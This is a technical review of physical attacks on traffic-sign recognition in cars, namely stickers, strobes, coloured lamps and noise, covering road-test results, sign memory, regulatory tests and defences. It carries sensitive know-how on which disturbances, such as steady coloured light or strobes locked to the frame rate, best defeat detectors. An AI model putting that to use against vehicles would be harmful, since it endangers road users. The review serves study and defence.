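| Severity to report | Lux from the lamp and from other sources, flicker rate, exposure time, row readout time, height of the sign in rows | Lux from the lamp and from other sources, the colour recorded from a white card, white-balance mode | Variance, brightness scale, picture size when adding the noise |
| Main control | Steady light of equal average brightness | White light of equal brightness | The same picture without noise, resized and saved in the same way |
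| Second control | Randomly timed flashes with the same peak and average | For overlays, a grey overlay of equal opacity | Real low-light photographs of the same signs |

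## What happens in a real vehicle

A detector test ends with bounding boxes and labels, but in a car several more steps follow before anyone acts on a sign. The camera photographs the sign dozens of times as the car approaches. Software links the detections across images, may keep the sign in memory until the car has passed it, and may check it against a map. A driver or a driving program may then respond to the result.

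A disturbance has to get past all of this to cause a failure on the road. The best evidence of how often that happens comes from printed stickers, so applying it to strobes and coloured lamps requires care.

### From a missed frame to a missed sign

Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second and the detector can recognise a stop sign from 50 metres away. At 35 mph the car covers that distance in about 3.2 seconds, which gives the detector 64 chances to recognise the sign. At 5 mph it gets nearly 450, so missing a single frame hardly matters at either speed.

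A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, and Wang and colleagues put the usual limit at about three seconds. With spatial memorisation, the car stores the sign's type and location and deletes them only after driving past that location, so it keeps the record even if a parked lorry blocks the view for a minute.

A vehicle that remembers the signs it detects will store false detections as well as real ones. If its map already contains the speed limit, missing a sign may not matter. A driver who has seen the real sign can ignore a wrong display.

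### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five possible models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they drove. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed-limit signs, and car 2 both, which made five pairings of car and sign.

For each pairing, the team tried to hide the sign with stickers made by three published methods: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of the dispute over altered stop signs; SIB (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019); and FTE (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The cars' recognition software is secret, so the team optimised each sticker on an academic model, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, to see whether it would also work on a car. Three methods and two models gave six stickers for each of the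 five pairings, or 30 combinations.

The team drove past each sticker three times on sunny afternoons, at the roof's speed limit of 5 mph. Each run began about 50 metres away, too far for the car to detect even an unaltered sign. A sticker counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it, meaning before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign.

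All 15 runs past unaltered signs produced the correct display. With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run, and the other two each succeeded in all three runs. The table shows the number of successful combinations beside the success rates reported in the original papers for models other than those the stickers were designed for.

| Method | Original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | 25 mph sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
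|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| All three | 51.6% (mean) | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Overall, the stickers succeeded 6.67% of the time, against 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure different things, because the original papers generally counted the frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted the drives in which the dashboard failed to show it.

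Errors in rebuilding the methods probably don't explain the gap. None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods themselves. When they repeated the original tests on academic models, their RP2 and FTE stickers did about as well as the originals, and their SIB stickers did better (84.5% against 60.5%).

The published rates also did not predict which stickers would work on a car. FTE had the highest rate, and its designers had reported success against one commercial vehicle, but it failed in every pairing. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one RP2 sticker hid the stop sign from car 2 every time. The 18.9% matches the share of outdoor frames in which two stickers designed for YOLOv2 hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues don't know why only car 2's stop-sign function failed. They suggest that the manufacturer may have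 tuned it to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older model.

Three runs per combination is more than earlier teams had managed on commercial cars, but still very few. A sticker that worked 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 5% of tests, so 0 of 3 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. Likewise, 3 of 3 is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The team argues that a few more runs would probably have changed nothing, because each drive already contained many chances to detect the sign. This argument has some merit, but all those chances came in the same sunlight with the same printed sticker.

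None of the 54 runs past a speed-limit sign with a sticker succeeded. Pooling them gives a tighter upper limit on the average success rate, about 5% if the runs were independent or 15% if the three repeats of each combination amount to one trial.

The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is much less reliable, because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, although the team tested cars from only four, and assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested.

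None of these tests shone a lamp at a sign. The light on the roof measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux, in which a sticker is easy to see but most lamps would add almost nothing. Lovisotto and colleagues' projected patterns had lost most of their effect on a GTSRB classifier by 600 lux. A car's resistance to stickers on a sunny roof is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a coloured lamp at dusk.

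### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the stickers had performed so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign and showed it for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had been. If the car had kept the sign in memory, a speed limit would appear on the dashboard as the car passed that place, and a stop sign would stay on display until then.

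Three of the four cars kept the sign every time, even after 60 seconds, and one second of viewing was enough. Car 1 never kept it, but the shortest delay tested was 20 seconds, so Car 1 may keep signs for less time than that.

The team proposes this memory as a major reason for the stickers' low success rate. That is plausible, but it fits the team's results poorly. Car 1 resisted all six stickers despite being the only car without lasting memory, and the only car that any sticker fooled, Car 2, had lasting memory. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter as well. Memory makes a difference only when the detector sometimes finds the sign and sometimes misses it. A sticker that never hides the sign from the detector fails with or without memory, and one that hides it during the whole approach succeeds either way.

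A car's memory of earlier signs can also spoil an experiment if the tester doesn't clear it between runs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test in which two production cars drove past fake signs made with an image generator, ten times per scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was empty. Otherwise, the car could have displayed a fake sign remembered from the previous run, which would have counted as a second success.

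### Scoring the whole approach

A car's memory of detected signs makes it harder to hide a real sign than to create a false one. A disturbance has to hide the real sign during the whole approach, because a single detection may be enough for the car to store it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. Wang and colleagues express this difference in two measures.

They divide the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the detector can find an undisturbed sign from d metres away, the car travels at v metres per second and storing a sign takes t seconds, the number of segments is

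m = d / (v × t)

Let f₁ to fₘ be the chances that the disturbance works in each segment. Then

chance of hiding the sign throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Testers rarely have measurements for exactly these segments. If they measured n equal stretches of road instead, they take the product over those stretches and raise it to the power m/n.

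A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can detect a sign from 50 metres away has five seconds before it reaches the sign. If it needs half a second to store the sign, the approach has ten segments. If a disturbance has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each segment, and the segments are independent, the chance that it hides the sign for the whole approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign with a 10% chance of appearing in each segment would appear at least once in about 65% of approaches.

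A disturbance is much more likely to hide a sign from a faster car. Suppose storing a sign takes a full second and the detection distance is again 50 metres. At 5 mph the approach has 22 one-second segments, and the same disturbance hides the sign in 10% of approaches. At 35 mph the approach has three segments, and the disturbance hides the sign in 73% of approaches. The slow driving on the car-park roof therefore probably improved the cars' results.

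The team also applied the hiding measure to printed stickers and academic models. The table shows the results for stop signs 0 to 30 metres away when the sticker's designer had full access to the model.

| Method | Frames with the sign hidden | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

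RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of the frames between 5 and 10 metres. On six academic models that the methods' designers hadn't used, the three methods hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, and the estimate for a whole approach to the sign was 12.6%. That estimate is much closer to the real cars' 6.67% than the original papers' 51.6% is.

These estimates depend heavily on how long a car needs to store a sign. The memory experiment showed only that one second is enough, so the team averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if storing a sign takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

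The formula also treats f, the share of frames in which the sign is hidden, as the chance of hiding the sign for a whole segment. If the disturbance hides the sign in 90% of frames during a one-second segment, a detector running at 20 frames a second still finds it in two. That is enough for software that stores a sign after one detection, but not for software that waits for ten. The real chance of hiding the sign in that segment could therefore be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on the car.

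### When every look fails for the same reason

The formulas also assume that success in one segment doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. This is often wrong for light on a sign, and the results can be too high or too low.

If a disturbance hides a sign in 90% of segments on average, and each approach has ten segments, its success rate over whole approaches depends on how its failures are distributed. If the segments are independent, it hides the sign throughout 35% of approaches. If it hides the sign throughout nine approaches in ten and has no effect in the tenth, the success rate is 90%. If it fails in exactly one segment of every approach, the success rate is zero.

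A strobe can come close to the zero case if its bands move from frame to frame, because they may then regularly leave the important part of the sign clear. At 30 frames a second, the bands from a 100 Hz lamp cycle through three positions, so a detector that can read the sign in only one of them still gets about ten good frames a second.

Whether ten scattered frames are enough depends on the software. A system that required three good frames in a row would never accept the sign, even if the bands spoiled only every third frame. Some strobes leave no clean frames. At 30 frames a second, the bands from a 120 Hz lamp stay in the same place in every frame, although the sign moves through the picture as the car approaches.

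A steady coloured lamp is closer to the 90% case because it changes the sign's colours in much the same way in every frame. If the detector mistakes a stop sign under blue light for a roundabout sign once, it will probably do so again a moment later, and the car never gets a correct detection to store. Extra frames help only to the extent that conditions change as the car approaches. The sign gets larger in the picture, and at night the headlights add more white light.

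The glowing ink in *The Fluorescent Veil* is also steady, and its estimated success rate can depend heavily on whether segments are assumed to be independent. At 200 lux it hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 91.59% of frames. Over three segments, that gives a success rate of 77% if the segments are independent and 92% if they all succeed or fail together. At 3,000 lux it hid the sign in 31.48% of frames, and the corresponding success rates are 3% and 31%. Ink designed to create a false detection still worked in 89.63% of frames at 3,000 lux, so a car with spatial memorisation would be very likely to store the false sign at some point.

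Both formulas cover signs that vanish or appear, but not disturbances that change a sign's label, as the stripes did in GhostStripe's road test. Wang and colleagues point out that the result would then depend on whether a later detection replaces an earlier one. If the first label stays, the most distant segment determines what the car displays. If later labels replace it, the nearest segment determines the displayed speed limit, and a driver approaching a stop sign might see the right and wrong signs alternate.

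A lamp's effect tends to be weakest when the sign is far away, so a car that keeps the first label it gives a sign would often store the right one before the light could do much harm. A car that keeps updating the label might replace it with a wrong one. The team left the question of which rule the cars follow to later work.

### Flickering signs on real roads

No published study appears to have shone a strobe or coloured lamp at a real sign and recorded what a commercial car's own sign recognition displayed. Neither the comma 3X study by Domeke and colleagues nor the Tesla recordings in *The Fluorescent Veil* tested a vehicle's own sign recognition.

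Electronic speed-limit signs offer the nearest substitute, because their LEDs switch on and off rapidly. Austroads, the joint organisation of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, has studied them for years. For its report *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs*, Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden (2020) consulted carmakers, who commonly named LED flicker as a problem. Flicker appeared to affect the readability of electronic signs more than anything else. A moving camera needs short exposures, which may catch the sign while some of its LEDs are off. Different sections of a sign can also flicker out of step, so part of a digit may disappear.

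iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a trial on motorways in Queensland, in which seven commercial cars covered 5,500 km. The cars misread electronic speed signs, or couldn't read them at all, 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels. These figures don't separate flicker from other possible causes, such as the sign's brightness, its position or the shape of its digits.

Some evidence suggests that flicker is not the main cause. According to ITS International, the Australian road operator ConnectEast noticed that cars read fixed metal signs very well but were unreliable with electronic message signs, which are common in tunnels. ConnectEast first suspected the signs' refresh rate, but after doing research it traced the problem to the software in some of the cars. Flicker could still be partly to blame, since better software might cope with the same flicker.

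Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* reports broad industry support for a minimum refresh rate of 200 Hz, at least on signs that drivers must obey. That may still be too slow for a camera with a short exposure. If the LEDs are lit for half of each 5-millisecond cycle, the sign is dark for 2.5 milliseconds at a time, and about 30% of randomly timed 1-millisecond exposures would record no light from the LEDs.

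A printed sign under a strobe is an easier case than a flickering LED sign, because its digits still reflect daylight or street light between flashes, while LED digits go dark. The Australian results are good evidence that commercial cars can have serious trouble with electronic signs, and fairly good evidence that flicker contributes. The same flicker would probably cause less trouble on an ordinary metal sign.

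### Maps and drivers

Many cars supplement the camera with other data. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* describes speed-limit systems that combine cameras with satellite positioning and maps. If interference hides a permanent speed-limit sign from the camera, such a car can still display the right limit if its map is up to date.

A map is less useful for a temporary sign at roadworks, and it can be wrong, as it sometimes was in the Queensland trial. When the camera and the map disagree, the result depends on which one the software prioritises. According to Austroads' *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles*, most manufacturers will continue to treat signs as the "ground truth" and use speed-zone databases as a supplement. If a car follows that principle strictly, a map protects it better against a missed sign than against a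 misread one.

Maps are unlikely to have affected the results on the car-park roof, because the signs stood there only for the tests and no map could have included them. Wang and colleagues also found no mention of any source except the camera for 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, including all the brands tested.

The driver is the last safeguard. If a strobe flickers too fast for people to see, the driver sees an evenly lit sign and can read it normally, whatever the dashboard shows. This helps only if the driver is watching for signs, and it helps less when the car itself acts on the limit it detects. Carwow notes that some cars pass the detected limit to adaptive cruise control, so a misread sign could change the car's speed before the driver notices. A fully self-driving car has no driver to correct the mistake.

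Wang and colleagues scored only the display. Their results don't show how a car would brake or accelerate after missing a sign.

### What the official tests require

EU law requires intelligent speed assistance in new types of vehicle from 6 July 2022 and in all new vehicles from 7 July 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2021). The system must find the speed limit and show it to the driver. If the car exceeds the limit, the system must either warn the driver or reduce power, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder.

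The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a car to identify a numerical speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after passing it, if the car had a clear view of the sign for at least one second. The rule applies by day and night, in "all illumination conditions without direct blinding sunlight". It excludes damaged or covered signs, as well as fog, heavy rain and snow.

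Testers check this with at least three different signs, including an ordinary one and one on an electronic message board. They must keep the positions of these signs out of the car's map data so the car can't look them up. A separate drive of 400 km on public roads covers towns, country roads and motorways, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness. The car may use map data on this drive. The displayed limit must be correct over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

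The speed-limit tests, in the version in force from September 2023, don't require a strobe or a coloured lamp, although "all illumination conditions", read literally, would include both. Only the electronic sign in those tests is likely to flicker, and the regulation sets no refresh rate for it. A car must warn the driver if something blocks its sensor, but the rule exempts temporary problems such as sun glare.

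Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets voluntary standards beyond what the law requires. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), the programme began checking speed-limit accuracy on real roads in 2026, after relying on test tracks. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards points for this accuracy on a route through three to five countries. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) sets out tests with three repeats on a closed track.

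| | EU approval | Euro NCAP | IIHS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | At least three signs, then 400 km on public roads | At least 2,000 km on public roads | Two signs on a closed track |
| Speed-limit accuracy | Every test sign, and 90% of the distance | More than 80% of the distance for two points | Rating system not yet set |
| Night driving | At least 15% of the distance | At least 10% of the distance | None |
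| Flicker test | None | None | None |

Euro NCAP gives credit for recognising changeable electronic signs, but at most half a point out of the 40 available for vehicle assistance. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the protocol doesn't mention flicker. In a similar protocol for lorries, Euro NCAP cautions that the test isn't meant to provide statistically significant evidence.

A car can score well on distance even if it updates late at every sign. If the speed limit changes every 3 km and the car displays the old limit for 300 metres after each change, it is still right over 90% of the distance. Under the EU regulation, testers check that each change happens within a "reasonable distance", but the regulation doesn't give a figure. Euro NCAP is stricter because it also counts changes, and accepts one only if the display changes within two seconds of the real limit, or within 10 metres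 at low speed.

Road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British automotive research company, show the difference between accuracy by distance and accuracy at speed-limit changes. The best car, a BMW i5, was right over 98.39% of the distance but at only 90.3% of the changes, Auto Express reports. The worst was right over 91.3% of the distance and at 74.3% of the changes, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. These results came from ordinary driving without deliberate interference, so a road test of strobes or coloured lamps would have to allow for the errors cars already make at about one in ten to one in four speed-limit changes.

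## Ways to make sign detection more robust

Engineers can counter flicker, coloured light and noise in four places: the sensor, the processing that turns its output into a picture, the detector, and the software that combines results from many frames. The best measurements are of sensors, but they describe picture quality rather than how many signs a detector finds.

### Global shutters and longer exposures

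A global-shutter sensor exposes all its rows at the same moment, so a flickering lamp can't create bands across a sign. The sign still gets brighter and darker from frame to frame, but evenly, so the edges of the digits stay intact. Each pixel needs extra storage to hold its charge until the sensor reads it out. Guo and colleagues note that Tesla and Baidu's Apollo platform both use rolling-shutter cameras, which offer a satisfactory balance between cost and image quality.

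Electronic signs would benefit less. LED panels typically light their rows or columns one after another, according to *VDFP* (2026), a study of flicker bands in video of electronic displays. A very short exposure of the whole panel would therefore catch only the few rows or columns lit at that moment.

Guo and colleagues also mention sensors that expose their rows in a shuffled order. This breaks a broad stripe into thin lines scattered over the sign, and shrinking the picture would average out some of those lines. They tested neither kind of sensor.

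A longer exposure weakens the bands without replacing the shutter. For mains lighting in 60 Hz countries, Wittpahl and colleagues recommend an exposure that is a whole multiple of 8.33 milliseconds, the time between two brightness peaks. LEDs flicker at different frequencies, but their designers only need to stay above 90 Hz to keep people from noticing. An exposure of 11 milliseconds (about 1/90 second) therefore catches at least one pulse from almost any LED.

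The brightness can still vary, as TIER IV, a vehicle-camera maker, notes in *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*. If an LED gives a very short pulse 100 times a second, most 11-millisecond exposures contain one pulse, but about a tenth contain two, and the LED looks twice as bright in those frames. On a printed sign lit by a smoothly flickering 120 Hz lamp, the same exposure would leave about 20% of the band contrast.

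Long exposures also cause motion blur. For a sign beside the road, the blur as a share of the sign's width is

blur / width = (v × T × x) / (Z × w)

Here v is the car's speed, T the exposure time, x the sign's distance to the side of the camera's path, Z its distance ahead and w its width. In an 11-millisecond exposure at 90 km/h, a sign 60 centimetres wide, 4 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead blurs by 9% of its width, roughly the thickness of a digit's stroke. A 1-millisecond exposure would blur it by less than 1%. The blur doubles at 10 metres and halves at 40, although a turn or a bump in the road blurs distant signs too. Joshi and colleagues report that blur of more than seven pixels lowered detection accuracy by 45%, but this figure must depend on how large the signs were.

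### Sensors built for LED flicker

In daylight, an 11-millisecond exposure would saturate an ordinary pixel because it collects 11 times as much light as a 1-millisecond exposure. Flicker-mitigating sensors can store more charge. Many automotive sensors already have some form of flicker mitigation, often with a proprietary algorithm, according to *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

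*Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes a design from the chipmaker ON Semiconductor. When a pixel's light-sensitive element is full, the surplus charge flows into a capacitor beside it, and the sensor reads both. A single exposure of 16.6 milliseconds covers a brightness range of 97 decibels, or about 70,000 to 1. A second exposure of 0.13 milliseconds extends the range to 120 decibels, or 1,000,000 to 1.

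The team photographed an indoor mock-up of a road at night, with a speed-limit sign that flickered at 100 Hz and was on for a tenth of each cycle. They also simulated 1,000 random timings for each kind of LED. The sensor detected the LED every time, provided the long exposure lasted longer than the LED's cycle.

Very bright LEDs are harder to record consistently because they saturate the long exposure, so the sensor has to use the short one. The short exposure would overlap the pulses of that 100 Hz sign in only about 11% of frames, and in the simulation the standard deviation of the recorded brightness then exceeded its mean. This probably matters little for a printed sign, because sunlight strong enough to saturate the long exposure would also be much brighter than the light from most lamps.

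Newer designs capture a wide range of brightness in one exposure. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* reports a range of 120 decibels from pixels with one large and one small light-sensitive element. Feng, Kagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Characterization and Tuning of a Charge-Splitting High Dynamic Range 4-Tap CMOS*, reached 126 decibels by directing each pixel's charge into four stores in turn, 100 times per frame, so that all four record nearly the same moments. But their pixels are 16.8 micrometres wide, with about 31 times the area of ON Semiconductor's, and the total exposure of 31 milliseconds would blur a passing sign. *A 3.0 µm Pixels and 1.5 µm Pixels Combined Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor* describes a sensor that adds short exposures to the long ones to reduce blur, but its range is lower, at 106 decibels.

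Carmakers need a common test to compare such sensors. IEEE's *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality*, from the international engineering association, covers flicker along with flare, noise and dynamic range. Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, from a maker of test equipment, gives its publication date as 21 March 2025. The working group had proposed three measures of flicker, which Deegan (2022), in *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, reviewed:

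- The flicker modulation index is 100 × (max − min) / (max + min), where max and min are the highest and lowest brightness recorded. It is particularly useful for rolling-shutter bands. If the lightest band is twice as bright as the darkest, the index is 33.
- The flicker detection index is the probability that a flickering light stands out from its background.
- The modulation mitigation probability is the probability that the recorded brightness stays within a set tolerance of the expected value.

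Wittpahl and colleagues tried the draft measures on 24 simulated combinations of lamp and exposure. An 11-millisecond exposure gave lower flicker modulation and better detection than a 5-millisecond one. The third measure gave implausible results because its reference was a steadily lit lamp. A lamp that is on for a tenth of the time never reaches that brightness, however well the camera smooths out its flicker. All three measures apply only to the picture, so a carmaker would still have to test the detector.

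Infrared light has a simpler remedy, a filter that blocks it. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) propose this against their own infrared display, which they tested on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* notes that the filter makes the camera less sensitive in the dark. The filter also doesn't stop visible light, and Kühr and colleagues built a visible-light version of their display too.

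### Rejecting an inconsistent exposure

HDR fusion protects a camera against blinding by a steady light, but a flash during one of the exposures can corrupt the merged picture. Domeke and colleagues therefore propose checking the exposures before the camera merges them. Their program measures the brightness of a short, a medium and a long exposure and compares each with a clean or recent reference. If one deviates too far, the program gives it a weight of zero or nearly zero and builds the picture from the other two.

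In simulated night scenes, the program detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. Some error is to be expected because the long exposure holds most of the detail in the shadows.

Domeke and colleagues haven't yet shown this on a commercial camera. Manufacturers don't give outsiders access to the separate exposures, so the team used its own reconstruction software and synthetic exposures. They corrupted only the long exposure, but real flashes could spoil two exposures at once, and the program can reject only one.

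A simulation can supply a clean reference image for every scene, but a camera on the road has only its recent frames, which may already contain flashes. Ordinary changes of light, such as an oncoming car's headlights, could also make the exposures disagree and cause false rejections that the simulation didn't test for.

The check added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three frames at 30 frames a second. It ran as unoptimised Python code, and a dedicated chip would probably be much faster. Domeke and colleagues also suggest lighting the scene more strongly and shifting the camera's timing slightly at random, so that regular pulses don't keep hitting the same exposure. They tested neither idea and didn't measure whether the repaired pictures helped a sign detector.

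### Retraining on signs under coloured light

*Simulated Attacks and Defenses Using Traffic Sign Recognition Machine Learning Models*, the September 2025 paper from Tunghai, tests retraining as a defence against coloured light. Lin, Yu and Chen added pictures of signs from their lamp experiment to the GTSRB training images and retrained YOLOv5. The training data grew from 39,544 to 41,280 images, about 4% of them new.

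They then repeated the experiment with the same three kinds of sign. The table shows the retrained detector's answers and confidence. "Gained" marks an answer that was wrong before retraining, and "lost" marks one that was correct before.

| Lamp | Room lights | Stop sign | 30 km/h sign | Keep right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | On | correct (0.72) | correct (0.90) | priority road (0.84), lost |
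| Red | On | correct (0.74) | correct (0.72) | priority road (0.95) |
| Yellow | On | correct (0.90) | failure (0.53), lost | priority road (0.90) |
| Green | On | correct (0.93) | correct (0.60) | priority road (0.84) |
| Blue | On | correct (0.83), gained | double curve (0.71), lost | priority road (0.91), lost |
| White | Off | correct (0.68) | correct (0.62) | priority road (0.60) |
| Red | Off | correct (0.90), gained | correct (0.80) | correct (0.48), gained |
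| Yellow | Off | correct (0.62), gained | correct (0.53) | priority road (0.67) |
| Green | Off | correct (0.38), gained | correct (0.68) | priority road (0.76), lost |
| Blue | Off | correct (0.62), gained | correct (0.72) | correct (0.67) |

After retraining, the detector's correct answers rose from 5 to 10 out of 10 for the stop sign, but fell from 10 to 8 for the speed-limit sign and from 4 to 2 for the "keep right" sign. It gained six correct answers and lost five, so its total rose from 19 to 20 out of 30, which is no evidence of a general improvement. Even that gain is uncertain, because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the retrained detector read the speed-limit sign only under white and red light when the room lights were on, but the table also lists a correct answer under green. If the text is right, the total stayed at 19.

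The errors on the blue sign also became more uniform and more confident. Before retraining, the detector gave the sign three different wrong names, with an average confidence of 0.59. Afterwards, all eight errors were "priority road", with an average confidence of 0.81. A confidence cut-off would therefore remove fewer of these errors.

Errors can move between signs in this way because a detector scores all 43 classes from one set of features, and training adjusts those features to reduce the total error. If many of the added pictures show stop signs in odd colours, the network may learn to rely less on colour, which helps with stop signs but changes the features that identified the blue sign. Wrong labels are another possible cause. Lin, Yu and Chen don't explain how they labelled the new pictures. If any pictures of the "keep right" sign were labelled with the detector's own wrong answer,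 "priority road", retraining would have taught it that mistake.

Some of the 11 changes may be due to chance, since two training runs on identical data rarely produce identical networks. Training once more without the new pictures would have shown how much the answers vary between runs.

The test also favoured the retrained detector. The added pictures came from the same laboratory set-up as the test, so the network could learn how one stop sign looks on one wall under one lamp. The detector's score of ten out of ten on the stop sign may not carry over to another stop sign or another blue LED. A fair test would use new signs, lamps and backgrounds, and would repeat the ordinary GTSRB test to check whether retraining had worsened detection of the other 40 classes. Lin, Yu and Chen conclude that the new model "remained unstable even after retraining".

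### Training with noise and bad weather

Larger experiments suggest that training on disturbed pictures can work well, mostly against the kind of disturbance used in training. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to between 0% and 100% of the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs used for training. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and they trained ten networks at each setting.

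Adding noise to just 10% of the training pictures made the networks much better at classifying noisy pictures, with little loss on clean ones. The strongest noise hurt results on clean pictures more, especially when it affected a large share of the training data. But the team tested each network only on clean pictures and on the kind of noise it had trained with, so the results don't show whether training with Gaussian noise also helps against other kinds, such as stripes.

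Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this, using traffic signs, in *From Snow to Rain*. They trained a small classifier on 19,610 clean pictures of 14 kinds of sign and tested it on artificial rain and snow at five levels. They also trained some versions on pictures altered with AugMix, a popular method that blends several general-purpose changes to a picture. For other versions, they used optimised pixel changes, or rain and snow generated by a separate network trained to imitate them. The table gives the accuracy in the heaviest rain.

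| Additional training pictures | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Optimised pixel changes | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Imitated heavy rain, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| Imitated heavy rain, most harmful version | 62.8% |
| Imitated light rain, chosen at random | 66.1% |
| Imitated light rain, most harmful version | 70.2% |

AugMix halved accuracy in rain and also did worse than no additional training in heavy snow. Yet earlier work that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite had found AugMix at least as good as the learned methods when only brightness or contrast changed. A method that works against one disturbance can evidently fail against another. The strength of the disturbance used in training also mattered, since training on light rain prepared the classifier better for heavy rain than training on heavy rain did.

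AugMix also made the classifier overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 54.6 percentage points in the heaviest rain, compared with 20.6 after training on the most harmful heavy rain.

Finding the most harmful version of each picture took ten optimisation steps, which made training much slower. Training on random versions gave most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation. None of these methods slows the classifier after training.

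Neither study tested coloured light. The obvious way to train for it would be to multiply the red, green and blue channels of the training pictures by different amounts, as a real lamp does, instead of blending in a translucent colour. This would be easy to do, but a network that learns to rely less on colour may get worse at finding small, distant signs, which have few other cues.

### Finding and removing stripes

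Software can also check for a disturbance before the classifier identifies the sign. Guo and colleagues built GhostBuster to do this for their own coloured stripes. It separates colour from brightness in a cropped image of the sign, then looks for rows where the colour changes in the same direction almost all the way across. It flags the image if these rows take up more than 10% of the sign's height. It ignores the top and bottom fifths because some signs have long horizontal borders there.

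In pictures from the road tests, this rule flagged 95.9% of the striped signs and 1.5% of the clean ones. A neural network trained for the same task was perfect on simulated stripes but found only 73.8% of the real ones. Guo and colleagues therefore chose the simple rule.

A second network then redraws each flagged sign without stripes. After redrawing, the classifier correctly named 70.8% of the signs it had misread, and it still named every clean sign correctly. A false alarm from the stripe detector therefore does little harm if it only causes a sign to be redrawn. False alarms would be more of a nuisance if each one alerted the driver, because at a rate of 1.5%, a car that examines 60 frames of a sign would raise about one per sign.

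The results for whole drives are weaker. With GhostBuster running, the classifier misread fewer than a fifth of the frames in 52.9% of the drives, including the 5.8% in which it made no mistakes. The simulated training pictures were also made from clean photographs taken at the outdoor test site, so the redrawing network may do worse on unfamiliar signs.

Detection took 7.7 milliseconds and redrawing took 16.7 on the kind of computer used in self-driving cars. Together they fit within the 33 milliseconds between frames, but leave little time for anything else on the same processor.

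GhostBuster would probably miss many stripes from an ordinary white lamp, because white light changes the brightness of a sign's white face but not its colour. Guo and colleagues describe the program as effective mainly against their own attack and others with similar stripes. They also surveyed city streets for accidental stripes and found none on signs under flickering road lights, which suggests that such stripes are rare in ordinary traffic, at least where they looked.

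Another published defence covers parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the detector's output changes, which would expose a small harmful patch. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* explains that this doesn't suit speed-limit signs, because covering one digit makes the limit ambiguous even on a clean sign.

### Voting and alarms over many frames

A car can also classify a sign in several frames and use the most common label. If a disturbance spoils 30% of frames independently, and always with the same wrong label, a majority vote over seven frames is wrong 13% of the time. If it spoils 70% of frames, the vote is wrong 87% of the time. Voting therefore works well against noise and moving bands, but it can make a steady coloured lamp more harmful.

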